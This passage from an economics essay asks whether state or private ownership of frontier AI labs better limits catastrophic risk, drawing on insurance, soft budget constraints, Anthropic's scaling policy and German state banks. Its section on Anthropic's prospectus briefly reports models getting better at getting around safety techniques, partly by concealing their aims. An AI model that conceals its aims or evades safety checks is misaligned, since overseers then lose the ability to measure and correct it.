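An owner with $2.5 trillion at stake could pay for only half of the harm, but he makes the same choice society would because he has too much to lose to take the gamble for $50 billion. The largest labs are closer to this point than one might expect, provided that a disaster would destroy the company's value and its managers care about that value.

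Trout's earlier work had treated judgment-proofness as the main distortion in AI developers' decisions, but in 2025 he concluded, to his own surprise, that it was not the industry's main problem. He thinks that competition for market share, the difficulty of keeping the benefits of safety research to oneself, and overconfident founders distort decisions more. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily absorb a $20 billion loss, although several start-ups probably could not. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover, not because it is the likely cost of a catastrophe. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion then, and its shareholders now have roughly 25 times as much to lose from a disaster, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its models are. Even so, Anthropic at its first-day price could not pay for half of a $5 trillion disaster.

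A failing lab's shares are worth little, so its owners lose almost nothing if a reckless release that might save the lab goes wrong. A rule that relies on what owners stand to lose is therefore weakest for failing labs.

### A state that wants to be first

The simplest safety argument for state ownership is that a state which cares about its citizens counts the whole $5 trillion harm as its own loss, not just the part a court could collect. In the example, such a state would refuse to release the model untested and would pay up to $49 billion for a perfect test.

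Suppose the state also places a value of $1 trillion on having the model before a foreign rival does, so the release is worth $1.05 trillion to the state. Releasing the model untested then has an expected value of $950 billion, and the state would tolerate a 21% chance of disaster, compared with 5% for the private owner. A perfect test is still worth $79 billion to the state, which is p(H − V) with the higher value of V. This is about four times what the private owner would pay.

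Testing can cause a delay that lets a competitor get there first. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, and whoever comes second gains nothing. The expected cost of the delay is about $5 billion for the private owner, who still runs the test, and about $105 billion for the state, which skips it. A state that has more to lose from a disaster than any company can therefore be less careful than a company, because it also has more to gain from being first. If the state valued being first at more than $4.95 trillion, the test would be worth nothing to it even without a delay, because it would release the model even if it knew the model would cause the disaster. A government might value being first this highly if it expected the rival to use the model to conquer it.

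Being first may be a real benefit to a country's citizens, in which case an official's job includes counting it. But most of that benefit comes at other countries' expense, so the extra $1 trillion largely cancels out for the world as a whole, while the risk remains. Officials may also ignore harm to foreigners. If a quarter of the damage falls at home, they would count a loss of $1.25 trillion and, even without a race, accept a 4% risk, almost as high as the private owner would.

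### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its people share the concern. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

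Anthropic wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that Anthropic thinks its current policies may be insufficient for claims arising from misuse, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. The company may be unable to buy some kinds of cover at a reasonable price, or at all, which would leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses".

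This is a warning to shareholders about their own money. Victims would bear any uninsured losses beyond the value of the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, similarly argues that the company describes AI's risks to its shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He suggests that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement", since it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter requires it to balance profit against the public interest. His examples of missing harms are mostly everyday ones, such as doctors losing skills because they rely on software. The gap between shareholders' losses and everyone else's is widest for catastrophes, where nearly all the harm falls on outsiders.

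thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks that Anthropic played down the danger, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and tried to sound like a normal company. Lawyers shape such filings, so neither the alarming passages nor the bland ones are good evidence of what its managers believe. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic even warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives it a reason to say less.

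### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance is the textbook remedy for a judgment-proof owner. An owner would not choose to buy it, because it would cover losses that otherwise fall on other people. But if the law forced him to insure the full $5 trillion, a fair premium for an untested release would be 2% of that, or $100 billion, and he would lose money on the release. If he ran a perfect test and the insurer could see a passing result, the premium would fall to almost nothing. He would then make the same choices society would, without the insurer having to own the lab.

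No such policy exists. Trout found that the largest commercial policies are worth a few billion dollars each, and that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover in total, which is 0.4% of the harm in the example. Forcing the lab to buy that much would raise the value of a test to the lab's owner from $19 billion to $19.4 billion. Trout also estimates that all American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital combined. Even if they spent all of it on the disaster and left their other customers unprotected, they could not pay for a quarter of the harm.

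Insurance cover specifically for AI is smaller still. In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That article drew on a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering paying large claims with their investors' money. Insurers have since been withdrawing from the risk. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies across 49 states. The same article says insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale.

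AI catastrophes are hard to insure for reasons besides their size. Insurers like to cover many independent risks whose probability they can calculate, such as house fires, and AI catastrophes are neither independent nor calculable. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that more than 80% of business deployments rely on just three model developers, so one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, citing a CNBC story, reports that representatives of Zurich North America said the technology changes too fast to assess and companies don't always know where their staff use it. In the same story, Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh argues that AI is a new way of causing familiar harms rather than a separate kind of risk. This may be true of a leaked database, but it does not help insurers price the risk of a pandemic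 engineered with a model's help.

Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, think that private insurance markets could struggle to cover a disaster costing a few tens of billions of dollars. Above roughly $50 billion, they consider it "all but uninsurable". They also warn that much of a disaster's cost would never be claimed. They estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which lost lives and property made up $56 billion. Most of the rest came from frightened people changing their behaviour. A lab that paid every ordinary claim in full might therefore pay for less than half of the harm.

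### Whether state backing helps

Governments already back private insurers against nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an American nuclear accident, and the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer of coverage. The arrangement encouraged insurers to enter the market and power companies to build plants. But Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not limit the harm.

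A similar cap for AI could make owners less careful. If a lab's liability were capped at $13.5 billion, less than the $50 billion gain from the release, liability alone would give the owner no reason to run any test. Only the fall in the company's value after a disaster would still deter him. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) avoids this by setting the cap well above what the developer could pay and making insurance compulsory. Trout would also make the developer alone liable, whether or not it had been careless. This helps when outsiders can't see how careful the lab was, because the court only has to establish that the lab's model caused the harm.

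State backing improves incentives if the state charges a premium based on the risk. If the government covers everything between the owner's $1 trillion and the full $5 trillion, and the risk is 2%, the fair premium is $80 billion. Adding the $20 billion that the owner expects to lose himself gives $100 billion, which is society's expected loss. Trout has suggested such premiums for disasters that no private firm can insure, and recognises that they would really be a tax on danger.

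But the government would have to know the risk. If its experts thought the chance was 0.1%, they would charge only $4 billion, and the lab would release the model untested. The premium would stop the release only if they thought the chance was above 0.75%. An official who sets the premium too low makes the same mistake as one who approves the release at a state-owned lab. A flat premium would be worse, since a lab that tested carefully would pay as much as one that didn't. Trout and colleagues report evidence that the federal programme for terrorism insurance, which they describe as a straight subsidy, has encouraged carelessness.

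AI developers could also insure one another. American nuclear companies own a mutual insurer, and Trout and colleagues credit it with an important part in the industry's self-regulation, because its members pay for each other's accidents and so have a reason to inspect each other. Inspectors from other AI developers would understand the technology, but they would also be rivals, and a lab might not want them reading its research. Another proposal would charge the rest of the industry for any damages left unpaid after a catastrophe, which would give firms a similar reason to watch each other.

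A different approach is to make labs pay before a catastrophe happens. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the report's co-authors, wants courts to add punitive damages to ordinary claims when a lab has come close to disaster. The damages would reflect the part of the risked harm that the lab could never have paid for, which is $4 trillion in the example. If one near miss in 10,000 leads to such a disaster, the extra charge for each should be $400 million. If the rate is one in a million, it should be $4 million. A judge could not determine from the near misses of 2026 which rate is closer to the truth. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophe, so courts may soon have to consider unrealised harm.

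Larger charges might also reduce the money available for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to other businesses. Making the developer liable directly increases safety spending, but it also lowers everybody's profits, which leaves them less to spend on safety. Either effect may be larger. In one case, the developer passes the liability on to its customers through higher fees, and nobody's safety spending changes.

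### When there is nobody left to pay

If a disaster killed everyone, no court, claimant or owner would remain. A founder, a shareholder and a minister would all lose their lives and everything else they have, and the law could not make any of them lose more. Every difference between owners that depends on who pays afterwards would therefore disappear.

Financial markets don't help either, because the price of Anthropic's shares contains almost no information about the risk of extinction, and a fall in that risk would do little to raise the price. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who believed him could still reasonably pay $83 for a share, because every other investment would fail in the same event.

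Extinction would also kill the owner. If he values his life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use when deciding how much to spend on preventing a death, he would accept a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction in return for $10,000. At the same rate, the price for all eight billion people should be $80 trillion. A very rich owner would ask for far more than $10,000, but not eight billion times more. A minister who thought only of himself would make the same calculation. Public and private ownership can still differ over extinction if officials care more about other people than owners do. They can also differ because a public manager keeps less of the gain from a shortcut and so has less reason to look for one, however bad the result might be.

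Insurers might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but argue that covering smaller disasters correlated with it may help control that risk. For example, if a lab had to protect its models from theft to get cheap insurance, terrorists would also find it harder to obtain them. The argument is weaker for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control, because there might be no smaller disaster to insure against.

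### When expected harm is infinite

The example assumes a disaster of known size, but nobody knows how bad the worst case is. This can change the result even if everyone agrees on the chance of a disaster. Suppose there is still a 2% chance of a disaster costing at least $1 trillion, and the chance of exceeding a given loss falls in proportion to the size of that loss. The chance of losing more than $10 trillion is then 0.2%, and the chance of losing more than $100 trillion is 0.02%. The expected harm depends on the largest possible loss.

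| Largest possible harm | Society's expected harm | Owner's expected loss, with $1tn at stake | Value to society of releasing untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | $20bn | $20bn | +$30bn |
| $10tn | $66bn | $20bn | −$16bn |
| $100tn | $112bn | $20bn | −$62bn |
| $1,000tn | $158bn | $20bn | −$108bn |
| No limit | Infinite | $20bn | Minus infinity |

In each row, the worst case is ten times as bad and a tenth as likely as in the row before, so each row adds the same $46 billion. If the harm has no upper limit, the sum grows without end. The private owner's sum stops growing once the harm is large enough to take everything he owns.

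The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up today for a small, guaranteed increase in consumption in a future that warming might ruin. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they cannot rule out extreme responses, and the probability of such responses falls only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman also made the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without any upper limit. As consumption approaches zero, the value of that dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so the calculated amount people should give up is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

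If harm were infinite, the standard economic model could not meaningfully compare public and private ownership, because it ranks them by total surplus, which would be minus infinity under both. Even if state ownership halved the chance of a disaster of every size, the expected harm would still be infinite, so the model would show no improvement. A test that caught 99% of dangerous AI models would appear worthless for the same reason. The private owner could still calculate as before, because his own losses are finite.

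Few economists accept that conclusion. One objection is that the world contains a finite number of people and things. Valuing all eight billion lives at $10 million each gives a worst case of $80,000 trillion. In the example, this makes the expected harm about $246 billion, which is five times the gain from the release but still finite. Also counting the people who might have lived in later centuries would give a much higher limit. Weitzman agreed that the sum needed some limit, but he pointed out that his model's answer depends heavily on which limit the analyst picks.

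William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including a strong aversion to risk and a society that cannot learn about the danger in time to act. People also cross roads and take dangerous jobs for modest rewards, so they do not treat death as infinitely bad, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption about very poor people. Infinite harm also makes options impossible to compare. If any chance of an unlimited disaster makes a choice infinitely bad, then releasing the model is infinitely bad, but so is holding it back when a rival might release something worse.

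The shape of the curve is a guess. If the chance of exceeding a given loss fell with the square of the loss, a disaster costing more than $10 trillion would have a 0.02% chance instead of 0.2%. The expected harm would then be only $40 billion, and society should release the model untested. Both curves give the same 2% chance of losing at least $1 trillion. Distinguishing them would require data on much larger disasters, which a state that owned the lab would not have either.

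Owners can still be compared without an expected value. If state ownership would make disasters of every size less likely, it is safer than private ownership whether the expected harm is $40 billion or infinite. But this method does not show how much delay or lost innovation the extra safety is worth, and it cannot be used to rank the owners if one is more likely to cause a moderate disaster and the other an enormous one.

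## Soft budgets and risks that never appear in the accounts

Another argument for private ownership is that private firms can go bankrupt. A state lab might continue for years with work that a private lab would have to drop when its investors stopped funding it. If reckless projects also tend to fail commercially, bankruptcy would make private labs safer as well as cheaper.

The argument goes back to Kornai's work on socialist enterprises. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) quotes the economist Gérard Roland, who describes how enterprises that could not fail kept demanding more and barely responded to prices, which led to general shortages. Most early explanations of soft budgets were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. But Dewatripont and Maskin's *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) showed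 that a budget can be soft even when the funder cares only about profit.

### Why funders rescue bad projects

Suppose every project needs 10 to start. A quick project finishes with that money and returns 15, for a gain of 5. A slow project needs another 10 to finish and also returns 15, so it loses 5 overall. The manager knows from the start which kind she has, but the lender finds out only after he has spent the first 10.

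By then he has already lent the first 10. If he closes the slow project, he loses that 10. If he lends another 10, he gets 15 back and loses only 5 in total, so he lends. He would have done better to promise at the start that he would never lend twice, but the manager would not have believed him, because she knows he gains 5 by breaking the promise.

The manager also gets benefits from the project that the lender cannot take from her, such as perks, experience and reputation. In the model, a manager with a slow project gains if she finishes it, but if the lender closes it halfway, she ends up worse off than if she had never started. She therefore applies for money only if she expects a rescue. Suppose 80 managers have quick projects and 20 have slow ones. If they believe the lender's threat to close slow projects, he funds only the 80 quick ones and earns 400. Otherwise, he funds all 100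 and earns 300. Without a believable threat, he would expect to lose money if more than half the projects were slow, and would fund nobody, so a soft budget can also stop good projects from starting.

Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money among several lenders. If the first lender has only 10, he needs a second lender to finish a slow project, and the second lender will want a share of the return. That return depends partly on how closely the first lender supervises the project, which the second lender cannot see. The first lender supervises less closely because he keeps only part of the return, and the second lender expects this. If weaker supervision would cut the return from 15 to 9, nobody will lend the second 10. Managers with slow projects know this and do not apply.

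Economists usually conclude that private funders can refuse further funding more credibly than states can. In many centralised economies the state was the only significant lender, and it could print money to keep a project going. A benevolent state is even less likely to refuse. Suppose finishing a project costs another 10 and returns only 8. A lender who wants profit would stop, but a state that also counts a benefit of 3 to the project's staff would continue, because 8 plus 3 is more than 10.

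In the model, how soft a firm's budget is depends on how many funders it has and how much spare cash each has. A single private investor with plenty of cash imposes as soft a budget as a ministry does, and a ministry that had to ask a divided legislature for every extra payment might impose a fairly hard one.

### A danger that asks for no money

The model relies on the lender finding out which projects are bad. A slow project is unfinished, so its manager has to come back for more money, and the lender then knows what kind of project it is. Everything wrong with the project is also a cost to the lender.

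A dangerous AI project can be quick and inexpensive. Suppose a project has an expected harm to outsiders of 8, and nobody can see this harm.

| Decision | New spending | Return | Hidden expected harm | Gain the funder sees | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a slow, dangerous project | 10 | 15 | 8 | +5 | −3 |
| Start a quick, dangerous project | 10 | 15 | 8 | +5 | −3 |

Any funder with enough cash, whether a ministry or a private investor, finishes the slow project. A private lender with no cash left closes it and prevents the harm, but only because the slow project needs a second loan. The quick project never needs one, so even the hardest budget gives no funder a chance to stop it. Bankruptcy removes projects that lose their funders' money, which improves safety only if those projects are also the dangerous ones.

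A badly run lab could be both wasteful and careless, but caution also takes time. Suppose a capable lab can build a model carefully in two rounds, spending 20 to earn 28, or hastily in one round, spending 10 to earn 15 and causing a hidden expected harm of 8. An investor who can pay for both rounds prefers the careful version, which makes a profit of 8 instead of 5. If the lab doubts that it will get a second round, it builds the hasty version, and society loses 3 instead of gaining 8.

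Dewatripont and Maskin find a similar effect in a model without hidden harm. Where lenders are small, capable managers avoid projects that are slow but very profitable, because they can't count on a second loan. Dewatripont and Maskin compare this with the short-termism that critics then saw in American and British finance but not in German or Japanese finance. In an AI lab, a hard budget could therefore encourage haste. This argument applies only if the careful version of a project eventually earns more, because even patient investors have no reason to wait for safety work that never earns a return.

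An official who could see the harm of 8 would refuse both projects in the table. The concern for other people that makes a state too willing to cover losses would then also make it stricter about danger, as in the standard model. When the official cannot see the harm, that concern still makes the state too willing to cover losses but does not make it stricter about danger.

### How hidden danger improves the accounts

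A project with a hidden danger can also look better than a safe one, because avoiding danger usually costs money. Economists have studied this in investment funds, where the manager may know much more about the risks than the investors do.

Suppose a manager with no skill bets the whole fund each year. She has about a 95% chance of beating the market by 5%, and otherwise she loses everything. The odds are fair, so the bet gains nothing on average. She has a 78% chance of five good years in a row and a 61% chance of ten. If 100 such managers made independent bets, about 61 would have a perfect record after ten years. Their investors could not tell them from skilled managers by their returns.

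*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) uses this kind of mimicry to show that unskilled managers can exploit any fee that does not penalise poor results. Their later article, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, finds that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their past returns alone. Postponing bonuses, or reclaiming them after a loss, does not solve the problem unless investors can also see what the manager is buying and why. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* adds that luck is especially easy to mistake for skill when a strategy's losses are very rare but very large.

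An AI lab that skips safety tests resembles a manager who makes such bets. In the next example, two labs sell similar models, but one spends 2 less a year on testing and so runs a 1% yearly risk of a disaster that would cost outsiders 800.

| | Careful lab | Reckless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | 15 | 15 |
| Yearly spending | 12 | 10 |
| Yearly profit | 3 | 5 |
| Expected harm per year | 0 | 8 |
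| True yearly gain | 3 | −3 |
| Chance of ten years without a disaster | 100% | 90% |
| Profit over ten years without a disaster | 30 | 50 |

An investor who compares the accounts will prefer the reckless lab. If investors want a profit of at least 4 a year, the careful lab will close under a hard budget, while a soft one would have kept it open. Paying bonuses only after ten years would not help much, because the reckless manager would collect hers nine times out of ten.

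A state owner who judged a lab by its spending and delivery dates would make the same mistake. But a state can choose to pay for the testing anyway if somebody persuades it that the tests are worth 2 a year, while a private investor would need a reason to accept the lower profit.

When a fund's bet fails, its investors lose their own money and the loss appears in its accounts. A lab's investors can lose only what they put in, so most of the harm from a catastrophe would never appear in the lab's accounts. Foster and Young's remedy also works less well for a lab. An investor who sees that a fund is betting everything on one event can work out the odds, but an owner who discovers that a lab skipped a test knows that it took a risk but not how large.

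### Whether private labs have hard budgets

The argument from bankruptcy also assumes that the government would let a frontier lab fail. Friar's November 2025 suggestion of a government guarantee made that less certain. Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) quotes her as saying that a guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and increase the amount lenders will provide for each dollar of equity.

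Suppose a data centre costs 100, of which lenders provide 60 and the owners 40. With a guarantee, lenders might provide 90 and the owners 10. The lenders would have little reason to ask whether the data centre will ever pay for itself, and the owners would lose 10 instead of 40 if it didn't. The guarantee would weaken both private checks on a bad project.

Friar soon withdrew the remark, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, promised "no federal bailout for AI", Tom's Hardware reported in *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cited unnamed officials who said the idea was not on the table. Albergotti's *Why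 OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025) argued that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

These denials are weak evidence, because a government can easily rule out a rescue before anyone needs one. The lender in the model would also promise never to lend twice. The likelihood of a rescue depends on how much the government would lose by refusing once the money had been spent.

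Senator Elizabeth Warren thinks OpenAI may be trying to make that loss as large as possible. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that the company might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that the state would have to step in. She noted that OpenAI had asked the administration for tax credits and loans, and for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act. Warren is a critic of the industry, and the requests do not prove that OpenAI intends this, but they cast doubt on Altman's statement that it did not want guarantees for its data centres.

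*Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, put OpenAI's commitments at nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years and its losses at $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Losses on that scale don't show that a budget is soft, because OpenAI's investors may expect very large profits later. In that case they are funding the slow but valuable kind of project that small lenders neglect. Until the profits arrive, such a project is hard to distinguish from a slow one that will never make a profit.

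The public stakes that politicians discussed in 2026 would give the government another reason to rescue a lab, because the government's shares would lose their value if the lab failed. But it might rescue a lab even if it owned no shares. If finishing a project costs 10 and returns 8, and the government puts a value of 5 on staying ahead of a foreign rival, it will pay. Threats to punish the managers may not deter them, because, as Dewatripont and Maskin point out, such threats are not very believable if the project needs the same people to finish it. This is likely in a lab whose researchers are hard to replace.

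Kalash's rule against automatic rescues would have the same problem, since a government could write the rule today and repeal it in a crisis. Having several labs might be a better safeguard. If a rival could take over a failed lab's data centres and hire its staff, the government would lose little by letting the lab close. A single national project would have no such rival at home, so its budget would probably be softer than any private lab's is today.

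### Promises to stop

A lab that promises to stop if its models become too dangerous has the same problem as a lender who promises never to lend twice. The promise becomes harder to keep after the lab has spent most of the money.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, and promised in it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version without the pause commitment.

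Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose a lab is halfway through a project that will cost another 10 to finish and will return 15, with an expected harm of 8. The lab counts all of the harm as its own loss. Whether it should stop depends on how much stopping would reduce the expected harm to the world.

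| Reduction in total expected harm if the lab stops | Net gain from continuing |
|---|---|
| 8 (nobody replaces it) | −3 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 1 (a rival releases a similar model) | +4 |
| −2 (a more careless rival takes the lead) | +7 |

The lender in the model breaks his promise because doing so saves him money. Anthropic argues that even a lab that cared only about safety might have to break its promise. The argument is valid if the numbers are like those in the last two rows. But the reduction in harm is at least as hard to measure as the harm itself, and the lab making the estimate will earn 5 if it continues.

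Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, goes further than the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would stop if it could trust the others to stop too. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a promise to stop only if others stop would rarely take effect. Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, but conclude that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation, since a law could stop every lab at once. A government could pass such a law without owning any labs, although it would not bind foreign ones.

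The old promise also discouraged Anthropic from looking for danger. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or a sharp slowdown. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he was an interested party. People notice a slow project when it runs out of money, but a dangerous model does not cause a shortfall in the same way, so somebody at the lab has to declare it dangerous. The more the declaration would hurt the lab, the more reason the staff have to find the evidence unclear. A state owner that threatened to close any lab reporting a serious danger would create the same pressure.

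Anthropic replaced the promise with nonbinding public goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest because a bad finding no longer triggers a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept. They still worry that if Anthropic reported an unacceptable risk and defended the release anyway, people would be much less alarmed than they would be by a pause.

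Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, work that required cooperation from many departments. He thinks the pressure came mostly from having a public goal that leadership supported, and less from the threat to stop training. But he saw no way to meet the later goals, such as protecting models from theft by foreign states, on schedule without a pause that might last years.

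In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely felt it had broken a promise, and that some now regard all such commitments by labs as worthless.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. Anthropic would lose little by delaying, since its rivals would be far behind or under similar constraints. The lender's example suggests that a company would keep promises like these. But Anthropic would have to judge its rivals' progress and safety from outside, and their most advanced models may be unreleased.

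Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe a policy like this would lead any frontier company to pause for long on its own. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 do not clearly refute him, because they were short and executives decided on them at the time.

### State and private banks in Germany

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let economists compare state and private owners whose firms had taken risks that few people understood. German banks had bought complex investments linked to American mortgages. Private shareholders owned some of the largest banks, and the state owned others, including the Landesbanken. Governments had set up these regional banks to finance local development, and the banks later expanded into international lending.

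The Landesbanken already had soft budgets. *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) cites an International Monetary Fund calculation that the banks' public owners gave them almost €9 billion in new capital between 1991 and 2005, much of it to cover losses. WestLB, one of these banks, lost almost €4 billion in 2003. When it got into trouble again in late 2007, its owners agreed to put in €2 billion, and within weeks they had to raise their guarantees to €5 billion.

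Hau and Thum studied the 29 German banks with more than €40 billion in assets, 13 state-owned and 16 private. They added up each bank's losses and write-downs from the start of 2007 to September 2008, using company statements and press reports. They could not get reliable figures for four banks. Relative to their size, the state-owned banks lost on average three times as much as the private ones.

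In five regressions with different adjustments, mainly for the banks' size and borrowing, the state banks had larger losses. The coefficients imply losses about 2.1 to 3 times as large, rather than 73% to 110% higher as Hau and Thum read them, because the regressions use logarithms. Separate figures from the German Council of Economic Experts show that public banks held 42% of the industry's assets and suffered 64% of the write-downs, or about two and a half times as much per euro of assets as the other banks.

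The study measured losses, not the risks that each bank had taken beforehand, and the state banks lost much more than the private banks. These results therefore do not show that the two groups held similar hidden risks.

Hau and Thum's main explanation is the quality of the supervisory boards, which oversee a German bank's managers. They collected data on the careers of 593 board members and scored each member on 14 yes-or-no questions about education, finance and management. The differences were large among the members who represented the owners.

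| Experience of owners' representatives | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| Worked in financial markets | 37% | 10% |
| Worked in American financial markets | 21% | 3% |
| Average finance score, out of 6 | 1.51 | 0.39 |

Banks whose boards knew less about finance lost more. Hau and Thum found little evidence that state banks did badly because they could not pay enough to attract good managers, since their executives earned only about 10% less. Across all the banks, higher executive pay went with larger losses.

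It is harder to show that poor boards caused the losses, because a competent board may be a sign of a well-run bank. Hau and Thum try to solve this by using the number of politicians and senior officials on each board to predict its competence. That method works only if political appointees affect losses solely by knowing less about finance. They might also push a bank towards favoured projects, or make its managers expect a rescue. With only 25 banks, it is hard to separate these explanations.

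The figures have other weaknesses. They stop two weeks after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, so they miss any later losses. Losses can also lead to state ownership. The state bank KfW owned 38% of the lender IKB before the crisis, but had to raise its share to 91% after IKB's losses. Hau and Thum do not claim that private ownership makes a bank safe, and they note that limited liability can tempt shareholders to take excessive risks.

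The study suggests that caring more about the public does not ensure that a state owner will notice hidden danger. The German state had the right to examine its banks' investments, but it appointed people who were poorly equipped to judge them. A government that took over an AI lab could make the same mistake.

In other respects the banks are a poor guide to AI. The mortgage losses reached their accounts within about two years, and the banks and the taxpayers who rescued them paid for much of the damage. An AI catastrophe might happen without any earlier sign in the accounts, and most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the lab. The government could also have appointed bank directors who understood mortgage investments. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so an expert board might notice careless work but still be unable to estimate the risk.

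In an updated study, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) write that research in many countries has since confirmed the link between competent boards and bank performance. But they found that German boards had become only slightly more competent since the crisis, despite new legislation, and that public banks were still behind.

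## When the government does not act for the public

The officials who oversaw Germany's state banks missed the danger, but nobody suggests they wanted the losses. In the standard model, Hart and colleagues set the official's utility equal to the welfare of everyone except the manager, so he minds a dollar the public loses as much as a dollar of his own.

They justify this by saying the political process aligns his interests with society's. In a democracy, that mostly means voters can remove him. But voters can punish him for a harm only if they learn about it, so the justification is weakest for hidden harms, which are the main worry in a frontier lab.

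### Politicians who take bribes or hand out jobs

Hart and colleagues later consider politicians who serve themselves, beginning with one who takes bribes. He decides only whether to sell the prison, and an honest official then negotiates the contract with whoever runs it. The buyer expects to get half of the total surplus from that negotiation. Many firms compete to buy the prison, so they bid the bribe up to that amount in return for an artificially low price. If the politician keeps the prison public, he can sell only the warden's job. The honest official could replace the new warden before signing a contract with him, so nobody would pay for the job. The corrupt politician therefore always privatises.

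In the earlier example with an irreplaceable manager, the surplus was 93.75 under public ownership and 75 under private ownership. If the basic service only breaks even, a corrupt politician would collect a bribe of 37.5 by selling the prison and nothing by keeping it, so he would sell and society would lose 18.75.

A lazy politician also makes privatisation worse, because he writes bad contracts that the government is then stuck with, and he fails to enforce them. Hart and colleagues describe a New Jersey detention centre that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR hired former warehouse guards and broke its contract by undertraining them. It also told guards not to share information with government officials on the site. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had not done all it could to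 enforce the contract.

Patronage has the opposite effect to corruption. A politician may give public jobs or inflated wages to workers who then vote for him, and if this is easier when the state runs the service, he will keep too many services in public hands. The extra staff may even make quality too high, which Hart and colleagues suspect was true of some European state airlines. They conclude that a reformer needs to know whether corruption or patronage is the bigger problem in his country.

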